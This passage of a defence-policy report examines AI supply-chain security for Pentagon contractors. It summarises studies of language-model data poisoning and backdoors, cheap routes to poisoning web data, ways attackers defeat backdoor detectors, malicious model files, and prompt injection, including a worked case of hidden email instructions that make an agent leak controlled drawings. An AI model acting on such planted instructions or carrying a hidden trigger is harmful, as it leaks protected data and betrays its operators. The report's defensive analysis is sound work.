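| Web data | Post text that developers will collect | 3.14.5, scans of files from outside sources | Poisoned text contains no malicious code |
| Purchased labels | Bribe a worker at the labelling firm | 3.9.1, screening people before they get access to systems with CUI | Workers at a supplier whose systems hold no CUI |
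| Downloaded base model | Publish a model with a backdoor in its weights | 3.4.4, analysis of the security impact of changes | Tests of how the model behaves |
| Model file | Hide a program that runs when someone loads the file | 3.14.2, protection against malicious code | Unsafe formats remain allowed, and scanners miss some attacks |
| Open-source packages | Take over a package that developers trust | 3.11.2, vulnerability scans | Malicious changes that nobody has reported yet |
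| Build scripts | Alter the script that selects the training data | 3.4.3, review and approval of changes | Scripts that the company treats as researchers' own files |
| Checkpoints | Replace or edit the saved weights | 3.1.5, least privilege | Changes by someone with legitimate access |

A small contractor that fine-tunes an open-weight model can't inspect the web data the model was trained on. AGORA's text of Section 1513 covers "data used in the development" of an acquired system, which on a plain reading includes that web data. But in practice the contractor can only choose its base model carefully.

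### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption. The team trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the data. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of clean text. They ran each combination three times, training 72 models in total.

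Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a fixed trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. The researchers tested for this by comparing the perplexity of the model's answers to 300 test prompts with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how hard text is to predict, and they counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

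The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents were enough even for the 13-billion-parameter model, which saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model, and they made up only 0.00016 per cent of its training tokens.

Souly and colleagues found a similar result for fine-tuning, which a defence contractor is more likely to do. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how often the attack worked.

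NSA's *AI Data Security* (May 2025), written with the FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, suggests adding clean data to "outnumber" poisoned examples. But the experiment by Souly and colleagues, published five months later, suggests that mixing in more clean data may achieve little. Training on clean data *after* the poison may help more. When they did this with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, the backdoor slowly weakened.

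The backdoor in this experiment produced gibberish, which is a simple behaviour to teach, and Anthropic's own summary restricts the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. The researchers didn't test whether the pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and their largest model was far smaller than today's leading ones. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also notes that the result doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

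### Whether more dangerous backdoors survive

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) followed up on the earlier study by testing a more harmful backdoor through the whole training process. Rando and Carlini worked on both studies. The researchers trained three models with up to 4 billion parameters, then turned each into an agent that types commands on a computer. The poisoned pretraining data trained the models to download and run an attacker's program when a trigger appeared. All later training used clean data.

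One trigger was a rare string of characters. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a target's machines, so the attacker wouldn't need to plant anything there. Most of the successful poison was ordinary prose that described the malicious command as normal practice, such as a note about a routine software fix, so a filter looking for fake conversations or strange strings would catch little of it.

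When 0.1 per cent of the training text was poisoned, the largest model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of prompts containing the file-path trigger and 10.5 per cent of those containing the rare string. For the smallest model, the figures were 13.1 and 2.1 per cent. The models almost never issued the command without a trigger, and they did as well as clean models on standard tests.

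But 0.1 per cent of that text was about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the attack produced a dangerous command on only 1.4 per cent of prompts, in a single run. Those 2,500 short documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the 250 longer documents that reliably produced gibberish in the 2025 experiment. Hu and colleagues didn't try the file-path trigger at these lower amounts, so nobody knows how few documents it needs.

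Later training removes some backdoors. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes one, planted during fine-tuning, that made models comply with harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2 per cent) made it work over 90 per cent of the time. Clean preference training, in which a model learns which of two answers people prefer, then deactivated it. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the same kind of training made almost no difference. One likely reason is that the preference data was about refusing harmful requests, so it directly opposed the first backdoor but had little to do with the second, which involved running commands. A contractor therefore can't assume that its own clean fine-tuning will repair a poisoned base model.

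### Getting poison into web data

Many large datasets are lists of web addresses, and some of the domains have expired. An attacker can buy those domains and change what the sites contain. According to the NSA guidance, an attacker can gain enough control this way to poison a dataset for about $1,000, and in one case for as little as $60. An attacker can also edit Wikipedia shortly before a scheduled snapshot, so that the snapshot includes the changes before volunteers reverse them.

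Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied a route that needs no purchase: comments on web pages. They simulated the comments, to avoid harming real sites, and estimated how many would reach a training set. Of the pages they sampled, 3.4 per cent had comment sections. Text extraction kept 71.9 per cent of the comments, and 5.5 per cent of the remaining pages passed the quality filters:

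0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent

Dividing the number of documents an attack needs by this rate gives the number of pages the attacker would have to try.

| Poisoned documents | Result in the experiments | Pages to try at 0.13 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | Gibberish after the trigger | About 190,000 |
| 2,500 | Malicious command on 1.4 per cent of prompts | About 1.9 million |
| 500,000 | Malicious command on 10.5 or 92.7 per cent of prompts, depending on the trigger | About 385 million |

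Automated software could post 190,000 comments, but 385 million would be hard to hide. The real numbers may be higher, since the simulated comments averaged only 38 words and the experiments used longer documents. Some developers have a model rewrite their web data before training. Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish attacks but kept about two-thirds of false claims.

They also trained models on poisoned comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. After fine-tuning on clean data, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 per cent of the effect, and one with 709 million kept less than 15 per cent. Hu and colleagues found instead that larger models were more vulnerable, so it is unclear how these attacks would affect the largest commercial models.

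### Malicious files and packages

There is better evidence of real attacks through model files. Many developers save models in pickle, a file format built into the Python programming language. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the model, which can run almost any program on the computer that loads the file. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickle files in 44.9 per cent of popular repositories on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. Researchers have found uploads there that steal passwords or open a remote connection for the attacker.

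*ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) cites one scan that found 91 malicious models among about 760,000, or roughly one in 8,400, and another that found 14 among 12,793, or roughly one in 900. The scans used different detectors and samples, so neither is a reliable estimate for the whole site, but they show that a company that regularly downloads models faces a real risk.

Microsoft (2026) distinguishes this kind of malware from a backdoor in the weights, which contains no program for a malware scanner to find. The counts above are of malware and don't measure how many public models have poisoned weights.

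Safer formats solve much of the malware problem. SafeTensors, for example, stores a model's weights without executable instructions. PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, has a restricted loader that blocks most functions in pickle files, but Kellas and colleagues found that in 15 per cent of the pickle-only repositories they sampled, it couldn't load at least one model. The maintainers of Flair, a language library, turn the restriction off so that their models will load. Users then have to rely on a scanner, which flags one of Flair's harmless models as suspicious. A contractor could avoid this by converting pickle files to SafeTensors on an isolated machine and deleting the originals.

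Software packages carry a similar risk. In the 2024 attack on xz-utils, an open-source compression tool, the attacker spent about two years on social engineering before planting a backdoor that affected remote logins. Tanveer (2026) notes in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* that the backdoor's visible symptom was unusually slow logins. Vulnerability scans look for known flaws, so they would not have caught the malicious version before someone reported it.

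### What integrity controls prove

A cryptographic hash is a short value computed from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved that exact file. Most of the other controls in the table build on these two.

| Control | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file matches the one someone fingerprinted | Whether that file was safe |
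| Signature | The key's holder approved the file | Whether the signer was honest, careful or hacked |
| Data ledger | Where data came from and who changed it | Whether the original data was accurate |
| Build provenance, a signed record of the code, data and machines used | Which inputs produced the weights | Whether the inputs were clean |
| Component inventory | Which datasets, base models and packages the developer declared | Undeclared components and unknown flaws |
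| Isolated build system | Outsiders and most staff couldn't alter the run | Poison in the approved inputs |
| Tests for hidden behaviour | The tests found nothing | Triggers and behaviours that the tests missed |

The NSA guidance recommends keeping an append-only ledger, whose entries can't be erased, and having whoever changes a dataset sign the new version. The developer should check the ledger's certificate before each training run and stop if it fails. For datasets made of web addresses, the publisher should record a hash of each item, and users should discard anything that no longer matches. That would defeat an attacker who bought an expired site after the publisher made the list. Hashes don't protect fresh web crawls, because there is no trusted original to compare them with. There, the guidance suggests trusting information only when it appears on many separate sites, and advises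 organisations that can't vet crawled data to avoid it for now.

The guidance also encourages buyers to demand certification that a dataset or model is free of *known* compromised data. A supplier could honestly certify a poisoned dataset if it didn't know about the poisoning.

### A poisoned dataset that passes every check

Suppose a contractor buys 50,000 labelled maintenance records to train a model that decides whether aircraft parts need replacing. A dishonest worker at the labelling firm adds 100 false records. Each describes a badly worn part, includes an invented inspection code and is labelled "serviceable".

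1. The firm hashes and signs the finished dataset, with the false records already in it.
2. The contractor checks the delivery. The hash matches and the signature is valid.
3. The contractor's ledger correctly records the supplier, the date and every later change.
4. An isolated build system checks the hash again, trains the model, and signs the weights and the build record.
5. The Pentagon verifies that signature and installs the model.

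Every control has worked, and together they prove that the model was trained on the dataset the firm delivered. But none of them checks whether a label matches the part's condition. If the model has learned the pattern, anyone who enters the code in a record can keep a worn part in service.

The controls would have caught a worker who changed even one record after step 1. If someone later discovered the fraud, they would also let the contractor identify every model trained on the dataset.

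To catch the false records earlier, the contractor could have a second firm relabel a random sample of 1,000 records. The sample would contain two false records on average, with about an 87 per cent chance of at least one. But if honest workers mislabel 1 per cent of records, it would also contain about ten ordinary mistakes, and the contractor would have to notice that two of the errors shared an unusual code.

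Downloaded weights have the same problem. Tanveer changed about 0.0002 per cent of the parameters of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, in under six minutes. The altered model produced a chosen word after a trigger, but its most likely next word stayed the same on all eight ordinary test prompts. If an attacker publishes such a model with a new hash, the downloaded file will match that hash. Checking the file against the original developer's hash would expose the change, so contractors should get hashes from a source the attacker doesn't control.

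### How well tests find hidden behaviour

The longest government effort to detect backdoors is TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes two main approaches. One is to look for statistical oddities in the weights, and the other is to work backwards from the model to reconstruct the backdoor's trigger.

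In a test on language models whose backdoors worked more than 95 per cent of the time, the four best detectors separated poisoned from clean models perfectly. On 12 models with less reliable backdoors, their results varied widely, and the worst were about as good as guessing. In an earlier test on question-answering models, though, weaker backdoors reduced most detectors' scores only slightly. Detecting weaker backdoors matters because an attacker who can use a trigger many times may be content with one that works occasionally.

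False alarms are also common, because clean models learn accidental shortcuts that resemble triggers. An image model might learn to recognise cows by the grass behind them. Reese and colleagues add that nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be sure the model is clean.

Microsoft's scanner, released in February 2026, relies on the fact that poisoned models tend to memorise the poisoned training data. It prompts a model to repeat fragments of its training data, then checks which fragments affect the model as a trigger would. Microsoft tested it on open models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, some clean and some with planted backdoors, and reports that it was effective with few false alarms. But the scanner needs access to the weights and works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, so it is less suited to a backdoor that makes a model write subtly insecure code.

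*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of the memorisation idea on a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional series. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor. This suggests that triggers based on meaning are harder to recover than fixed phrases, although the test did not use Microsoft's full scanner.

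Detectors also do much worse against attackers who know how they work. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. When the attacker adapted to the method, it found no part of the trigger in any of 16, and the backdoors in the eight models with added noise still worked every time. Tanveer's scanner raises too many false alarms. It labelled four of five poisoned models as backdoored and the fifth as suspicious, but it also labelled all 17 clean models as suspicious.

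Some hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, have no single trigger phrase. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with behaviours like this and found that success in uncovering them depended heavily on the method used to train them in. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a method that worked on all seven AuditBench models tested. The researchers had screened 13 models and kept only those that showed their behaviour clearly, so the method may work less well on subtler cases.

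### What a certificate could cover

An assessor could test most of the integrity controls directly. For example, the assessor could change one byte in a copy of an approved dataset and see whether the training system still runs on it. The assessor could also pick a released model at random and ask the company to trace it to its data, code and base model. Then the assessor could compare the component inventory with what is on the build machines. A rule that allows only safe file formats would be equally easy to check. These tests have clear results, so they would suit CMMC's pass-or-fail objectives. They would address most tampering after approval and much of the malware risk.

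A certificate can't establish that the approved data was trustworthy or that a model has no backdoor. The Pentagon could require companies to run specified detection tests and submit the results, but it shouldn't treat a clean result as proof. It also couldn't reject every model that a scanner flags, since a scanner like Tanveer's would have blocked all the clean ones. For critical systems, Reese and colleagues recommend testing by a dedicated red team (specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses) or a certification body, along with monitoring after deployment. Hu and colleagues also favour controls after deployment, such as limiting an agent's permissions and checking risky commands before they run, because these can stop a malicious command even if nobody has found the backdoor.

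## Securing hosted models and AI agents

Many defence contractors will use a model that another company hosts, such as a chatbot in a browser, and never train their own. Under the contract clause *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), a contractor that puts CUI in such a service must "require and ensure" that the service meets the FedRAMP Moderate baseline or its equivalent. An engineer who pastes notes from a controlled drawing into a chatbot has put CUI in a cloud service. Encrypting the notes first would not avoid the rule, because the U.S. Department of War's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Program (CMMC) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) treats encrypted CUI as CUI.

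### Which AI services may hold CUI

On the traditional route through FedRAMP, the government's cloud security programme, a provider documents its security against the controls in SP 800-53, hires an outside assessor and finds a federal agency to sponsor it. The documents can run to thousands of pages. In 2025 FedRAMP announced a faster route called 20x, and that August the General Services Administration, which runs the programme, gave priority to reviews of AI services (GSA, 2025). FedTech's *FedRAMP 20x Is Live. Now What?* (2026) explains that a 20x provider needs no sponsor. The provider shows how its existing practices satisfy a set of key security indicators, and reports on its security in near real time instead of once a year.

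New rules in summer 2026 also changed FedRAMP's terminology. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), FedRAMP now issues "certifications" instead of "authorizations". Low, Moderate and High have become Classes B, C and D, and a new Class A is for providers that plan to move up later. The rules become compulsory on 1 January 2027, and the traditional route stays open until 11 June, according to FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x widely available to cloud services* (2026).

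In November, FedRAMP listed 557 certified services, including 37 under 20x. The table shows some AI services a contractor might consider. It draws on FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* and, for the first row, on OSIbeyond's *CMMC Is Getting an AI Upgrade*, a compliance vendor's guide from earlier in the year.

| Service | Status | Suitable for a contractor's CUI? |
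|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot in GCC High, Azure OpenAI in Azure Government, Amazon Bedrock in GovCloud | FedRAMP High | Yes |
| Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform | Class C, the first full 20x certification at that level | Probably |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and OpenAI's API Platform | Class C, from the 20x pilot | Probably |
| Gemini for Government | Class B, from the 20x pilot | No |
| Anthropic's products in the 20x process | Not yet certified | Not yet |

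Certification covers a particular service, not the model it runs. OpenAI (2026) obtained its certification for ChatGPT Enterprise and the API Platform, so an engineer's personal ChatGPT account wouldn't qualify even if it ran the same model.

The two "probably" entries reflect a gap between FedRAMP's new rules and the Pentagon's. The Pentagon's July guidance accepts a provider with FedRAMP Moderate authorisation but mentions neither 20x nor Class C. A contractor has a good argument that Class C should qualify, because it is the successor to Moderate. But 20x measures indicators, while the clause refers to the requirements of the Moderate baseline. A cautious contractor would ask its contracting officer for a written answer before uploading anything.

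A provider without a certificate can still qualify as equivalent, but Crowell & Moring's *No Longer Cloudy* explains that an independent assessor must find that it fully complies with the baseline, and the provider must supply the evidence. A contractor can also avoid the cloud rule by running an open-weight model on its own machines, which must then meet the 110 requirements.

### Impact levels for services the Pentagon buys

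Different rules apply when a company hosts a model for the Pentagon instead of using one for its own contract work. Crowell & Moring's *The Department of Defense Updates Security Requirements for Cloud Services* describes a separate security guide for companies that provide cloud services to the Pentagon. The guide sorts services by impact level. Compass IT Compliance's *Understanding DoD Impact Levels for Cloud Security* summarises the levels as follows.

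| Impact level | Information |
|---|---|
| 2 | Public or non-critical |
| 4 | CUI |
| 5 | More sensitive CUI, mission-critical information and national security systems |
| 6 | Classified, up to Secret |

FedRAMP Moderate alone qualifies a service only for Impact Level 2, according to Knox Systems' *What Is DoD Impact Level 4?* (2026). To host the Pentagon's CUI, a service needs a provisional authorisation at Impact Level 4 or 5 from the Defense Information Systems Agency. So a contractor could use a FedRAMP Moderate chatbot to summarise controlled test reports for its own engineers, but it couldn't sell that chatbot to a Pentagon office to summarise the same reports. A framework under Section 1513 would have to cover both arrangements, since the section applies to hosting as well as development.

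### Where responsibility can fall between companies

A hosted model usually involves a developer that trained it, a cloud host that runs it and a contractor that connects its own files to it. Even if each company does its own job properly, a security task can go undone because each assumes another is handling it.

| Task | Who is best placed to do it | How it could go undone |
|---|---|---|
| Patching and encrypting the servers | Host | The contractor signs up for the host's ordinary service instead of the certified one |
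| Choosing secure settings | Contractor | It assumes that a certified service is secure by default |
| Testing the model against hostile text | Developer for the model, contractor for the tools it connects | The developer never sees the contractor's tools, and the contractor relies on the developer's tests |
| Reviewing a new model version | Contractor, with notice from the developer | The host installs the version as a routine update |
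| Watching prompts and answers for misuse | Contractor, with the host's logs | The host watches its network but not the content |

A cloud provider's authorization may not be enough if the customer doesn't use the service as the authorization requires. According to Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization*, its approvals at Levels 2, 4 and 5 are conditional on customers using both Assured Workloads and a paid support plan.

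The contractor carries most of the legal risk. The clause requires it to ensure that the host meets the security baseline, reports incidents and preserves evidence. Federal News Network's *DoD’s new memo puts stricter requirements on cloud providers* explains that the contractor must also coordinate everyone involved when the host has an incident. But a developer that licenses a model to the host and never handles CUI has no duties under the clause, although it may be the only company able to explain why the model misbehaved. The contractor would need the host to secure the developer's help by contract.

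Under the Pentagon's guidance, a company that only resells a cloud service doesn't become a cloud provider, but one that modifies the service may. A start-up that builds a drawing-search assistant on top of a certified model service could therefore need its own certificate. Since 2 November, product pages on FedRAMP's marketplace have shown buyers which outside services a product relies on and whether those services are certified.

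### Attacks that arrive as ordinary text

Perplexity's certified service includes live web search, so it reads pages that anyone could have written. That exposes it to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the model in a web page, a supplier's PDF or an email. The text comes in through a channel the company keeps open on purpose, and the model acts on it using permissions the company granted.

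The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can stop SQL injection by sending the database its commands and data separately. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, so they cannot be separated in the same way. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a trusted program that an outsider can trick into misusing its privileges. Detectors and special training can make such attacks harder, but Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the agency as saying they "may never be totally mitigated". The NCSC advises organisations to manage the remaining risk through the design and operation of the whole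 system.

### How well defences work

The agency published that assessment in December 2025, and models have since become much harder to fool. By autumn 2026, human-written attacks from a large public competition worked less than 1 per cent of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a more persistent attacker could do better.

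The Google DeepMind team built 100 scenarios in which a model used software tools to do a task for a user. In each, one tool returned text that the attacker controlled. The attack succeeded if the model made a particular, unrelated tool call, such as recording someone's health data while booking a tutor. Sixteen cooperating AI agents revised the text after each failure, with up to 320 attempts per scenario.

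Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant of the seven models, withstood 150 attempts in 87 per cent of the scenarios and all 320 in 66 per cent. Three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, held out in only 1 per cent. Running an open-weight model in-house is a simple way for small contractors to avoid the cloud rule, but it may leave them with a model that is much easier to manipulate.

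These results came from the strongest attacker, which also ran on Gemini 4 Argon. Weaker attackers almost never beat Argon within 150 attempts, so a model's resistance to today's attackers is weak evidence of how it will fare against next year's. However, the researchers switched off Google's separate defences, and the unwanted actions were harmless, so the models had less reason to refuse them. A spy emailing a contractor would also get fewer attempts and less feedback, but could practise on the same commercial model first.

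*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started from prompt injections that a browser agent had encountered on real websites. These worked on only a few per cent of tasks when replayed unchanged. After an automated attacker revised them, they succeeded 79 per cent of the time on average across the agents tested. Some models followed injections that they could detect when asked to look for them.

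False alarms limit the use of detectors. GPT-6 Astra, which had the best overall detection score among the general models, wrongly flagged about 14 to 15 per cent of clean pages. At that rate, an agent reading 200 harmless pages a day would trigger roughly 28 to 30 false alarms. Chen and colleagues' small text detectors wrongly flagged 1.4 to 7.4 per cent, or about 3 to 15 pages a day. But these detectors were trained on pages from the same collection, so they may do worse on unfamiliar attacks.

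Other tests also found that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that, averaged across defences on one small model, the best attack's success rate rose from 21.7 to 41.8 per cent when the attacker could adapt. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), adaptive attacks compromised defended web agents about 92 per cent of the time on average. A vendor's claim that its product blocks 98 per cent of known injections is therefore weak evidence that the product is secure.

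Defences outside the model have done better. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tests one of them, Progent, which enforces a permission policy on an agent. Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, and an attack tailored to it succeeded only 2.6 per cent of the time. However, the researchers wrote that attack by hand, which is a milder test than an automated search.

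*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine defence configurations using more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary program code, which checked answers before users received them, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. But the attacks targeted secrets planted in the model's instructions, and a filter can search for those directly. A tolerance from a controlled drawing would be harder for a filter to detect if the model had reworded it.

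Even a low success rate adds up. If each hostile email had a 4.2 per cent chance of working, independently of the others, 50 emails would give the attacker about an 88 per cent chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.958^50 ≈ 0.88

A contractor should therefore assume that an attacker will sometimes control its agent, and limit what the agent can do when that happens.

### Treating an agent as an account

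CMMC gives contractors a reasonable way to secure AI agents. Requirement 3.1.1 already covers processes that act on behalf of authorised users, which include AI agents. A contractor can manage an agent much as it would manage a new employee's account, but it should trust the agent's judgement less.

The agent needs its own account, and the logs should record which employee it was working for. If it runs under an engineer's login, the logs will show that the engineer opened every file the agent opened, and the company won't be able to reliably trace actions to individuals, which 3.3.2 requires. It would also help to log the prompt, the documents the agent retrieved, the model version and each tool call.

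Companies should apply least privilege (3.1.5) to each task an agent performs rather than to the employee who requests it. An engineer may have good reason to open any drawing in the company, but an agent answering that engineer's question about one bracket does not. The company can give the agent access to the bracket's project folder and revoke the access when the task ends.

Level 2 does not require a person to approve an agent's actions. An AI module could require approval for consequential actions, such as sending files outside the company, changing an approved drawing or giving someone access. The list should be short, because an employee who has to approve 100 actions a day will soon stop reading them. Ordinary program code, not the model, should generate the approval screen and show the actual recipient and attachments. A manipulated model might otherwise describe the action misleadingly.

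Adding an agent is also a system change. Under the Pentagon's guidance, companies should analyse the security impact first (3.4.4), check how the change affects the flow of CUI (3.1.3), and update the security plan afterwards. A major change in functionality, or one that needs a security approach the assessed system didn't have, may require a new assessment. Adding an agent that can act on email could plausibly meet either condition.

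### An agent with access to email and CUI

Suppose a manufacturer gives an agent access to its sales mailbox and its store of 4,000 controlled drawings so the agent can draft replies to customers. The model runs on a service with FedRAMP Moderate authorisation. An outsider sends a request for a quotation containing hidden instructions to look up a particular part's dimensions and include them in the reply.

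| Step | Relevant requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | 3.13.1 and 3.13.6, boundary protection and blocking by default | It gets through, because the company accepts email from new customers |
| The company scans it | 3.14.2 and 3.14.5, malware protection | The scan finds nothing, because the message contains no malicious code |
| The agent logs in to the drawing store | 3.5.1 and 3.5.2, identification and authentication | The login is valid |
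| The agent searches for the part | 3.1.2 and 3.1.5, permitted functions and least privilege | The search succeeds if the agent's permissions cover that drawing |
| The agent sends the reply | 3.1.3, control of the flow of CUI | The CUI leaves unless something outside the model stops it |
| Someone investigates | 3.3.1 and 3.3.2, logs and traceability | The logs show what happened, if they include the agent's searches and messages |

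The controls in the first three rows work as designed but do not reduce the loss. The controls in the next two rows determine how much the company loses. An agent that can open every drawing lets the attacker ask for any of the 4,000, while limiting its access to the 40 drawings in one customer's project caps the exposure at 1 per cent of the store. Controlling the flow of information could prevent the loss entirely, for example by blocking all outside messages from any session that has opened CUI. The block must cover web searches and links as well as email, since an agent can put information into a search term.

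A stronger design would use two agents. One reads outside email but can't open the drawing store, and the other searches the store but never sees outside text and can't send messages. An employee passes questions between them. The company would lose much of the convenience it wanted. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports a similar objection to another proposed fix, quoting its author as acknowledging that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents."

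CMMC's scoring doesn't reflect which of these controls matter most in this case. A company that fails requirement 3.1.3 loses 1 point and is allowed to postpone the repair. Malware scanning did nothing in this case, but a company that fails to do it loses 3 points and can't receive even conditional status. An AI module could require enforced limits on outgoing CUI for any agent that handles CUI and reads text from outsiders.

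### What should count as an incident

The 72-hour reporting duty applies to "cyber incidents", which the clause defines as actions through computer networks that result in a compromise, or in an "actual or potentially adverse effect" on a system or the information in it. A compromise includes any disclosure of information to unauthorised people. An incident therefore doesn't require a break-in, and the definition already covers some cases of model manipulation.

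| What happens | Reportable under the present clause? | Sensible treatment in an AI rule |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads hostile text and ignores it | Probably not | Log it |
| The agent opens CUI for an attacker, but a filter blocks the reply | Unclear; it may be a "potentially adverse effect" | Short report |
| The agent sends CUI to an outsider | Yes | Full report |
| The agent changes a dimension in a controlled drawing | Yes, as an adverse effect on information | Full report |
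| A model sold to the Pentagon gives manipulated advice, from a system with no CUI | Usually not | Full report if the Pentagon may have relied on it |

A good threshold for reporting would be an action that the model took or attempted at an outsider's direction and without its user's authorisation. A requirement to report every hostile message would cover much of a company's junk mail. Even reports of blocked attempts would be useful to the Pentagon, because the same text might work against another contractor with a weaker filter.

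The contractor standards were also not written with models that cross system boundaries on their own in mind. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that some models did this in 2026. The clause doesn't specify who must take the "actions", so it could cover a model that acts without any attacker. An AI rule should explicitly include such cases, or a company could argue that its own software had merely malfunctioned.

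The contractor's duties after reporting an incident also need changes. The duty to hand over malicious software covers only software and firmware, so it leaves out hostile text written in plain English. The duty to preserve system images would miss most of the evidence about a hosted model if the contractor imaged only its own computers. An AI rule could instead require the contractor and host to keep the hostile text, the full session record and the exact model version, since investigators may be unable to reproduce the behaviour after the host replaces the model.

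## Checking compliance and what it costs

The Pentagon can check a contractor's security through self-assessment, private assessors or its own assessors. Since July 2026, when it suspended compulsory third-party certification, it has relied mainly on self-assessment. AI requirements would need the same kinds of checks, so companies' record of compliance on ordinary networks is a reasonable guide to how well they would follow the AI requirements.

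### How accurate self-assessments are

Companies that handle CUI have had to score themselves since late 2020, and some of the scores were badly wrong. The defence contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104 out of 110 in January 2021. According to the Justice Department, a consultant told MORSECORP in July 2022 that its real score was −142, but the company didn't correct its entry until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena. It paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle.

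Assessors gave another contractor, LOGZONE, a score of −170. The lowest possible score is −203, so the company avoided at most 33 points in deductions. It can't have met more than six of the 44 requirements that carry deductions of up to 5 points each.

These are extreme cases, and they don't show how far a typical company overstates its score. Having the Pentagon's own assessment centre (DIBCAC) recheck a random sample of self-assessments would show that much better. Weaker signs suggest that the problem is common. *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, traces CMMC's origin to a 2019 finding by the Pentagon's inspector general that contractors didn't consistently meet the CUI requirements. *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors* (Poireault, 2026) reported that some 80,000 companies were due for third-party checks and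 that 1 per cent felt fully prepared. Summit 7's *The DoD Said This Was Out of Scope* puts the share of contractors that never implemented the controls at about 75 per cent, but Summit 7 is a compliance company that sells help with implementing them.

Some of the errors are probably honest. A small manufacturer may not know that failing one assessment objective fails the whole requirement. But a company that scores itself generously can win contracts it would otherwise lose, so the errors probably skew toward scores that are too high.

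### The threat of a lawsuit

The main deterrent is the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment. Employees can start a case themselves and receive a share of the money. A whistleblower started the MORSECORP case.

On 3 November 2026, the Justice Department announced a $13 million settlement with the aerospace contractors ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) sets out the allegations, which cover claims for payment between January 2018 and October 2024. The companies allegedly:

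- stored engineering documents, including covered defense information, with a cloud provider without ensuring that it met the required baseline;
- had no system security plans for much of the period;
- left required controls incomplete;
- didn't carry out plans to correct the gaps;
- submitted inaccurate assessments.

The government didn't allege that anyone had broken in. A contractor can therefore face a large bill for poor security or false paperwork even if no information leaks. An engineer who uploads controlled drawings to an uncertified chatbot creates much the same problem as the one in the first allegation.

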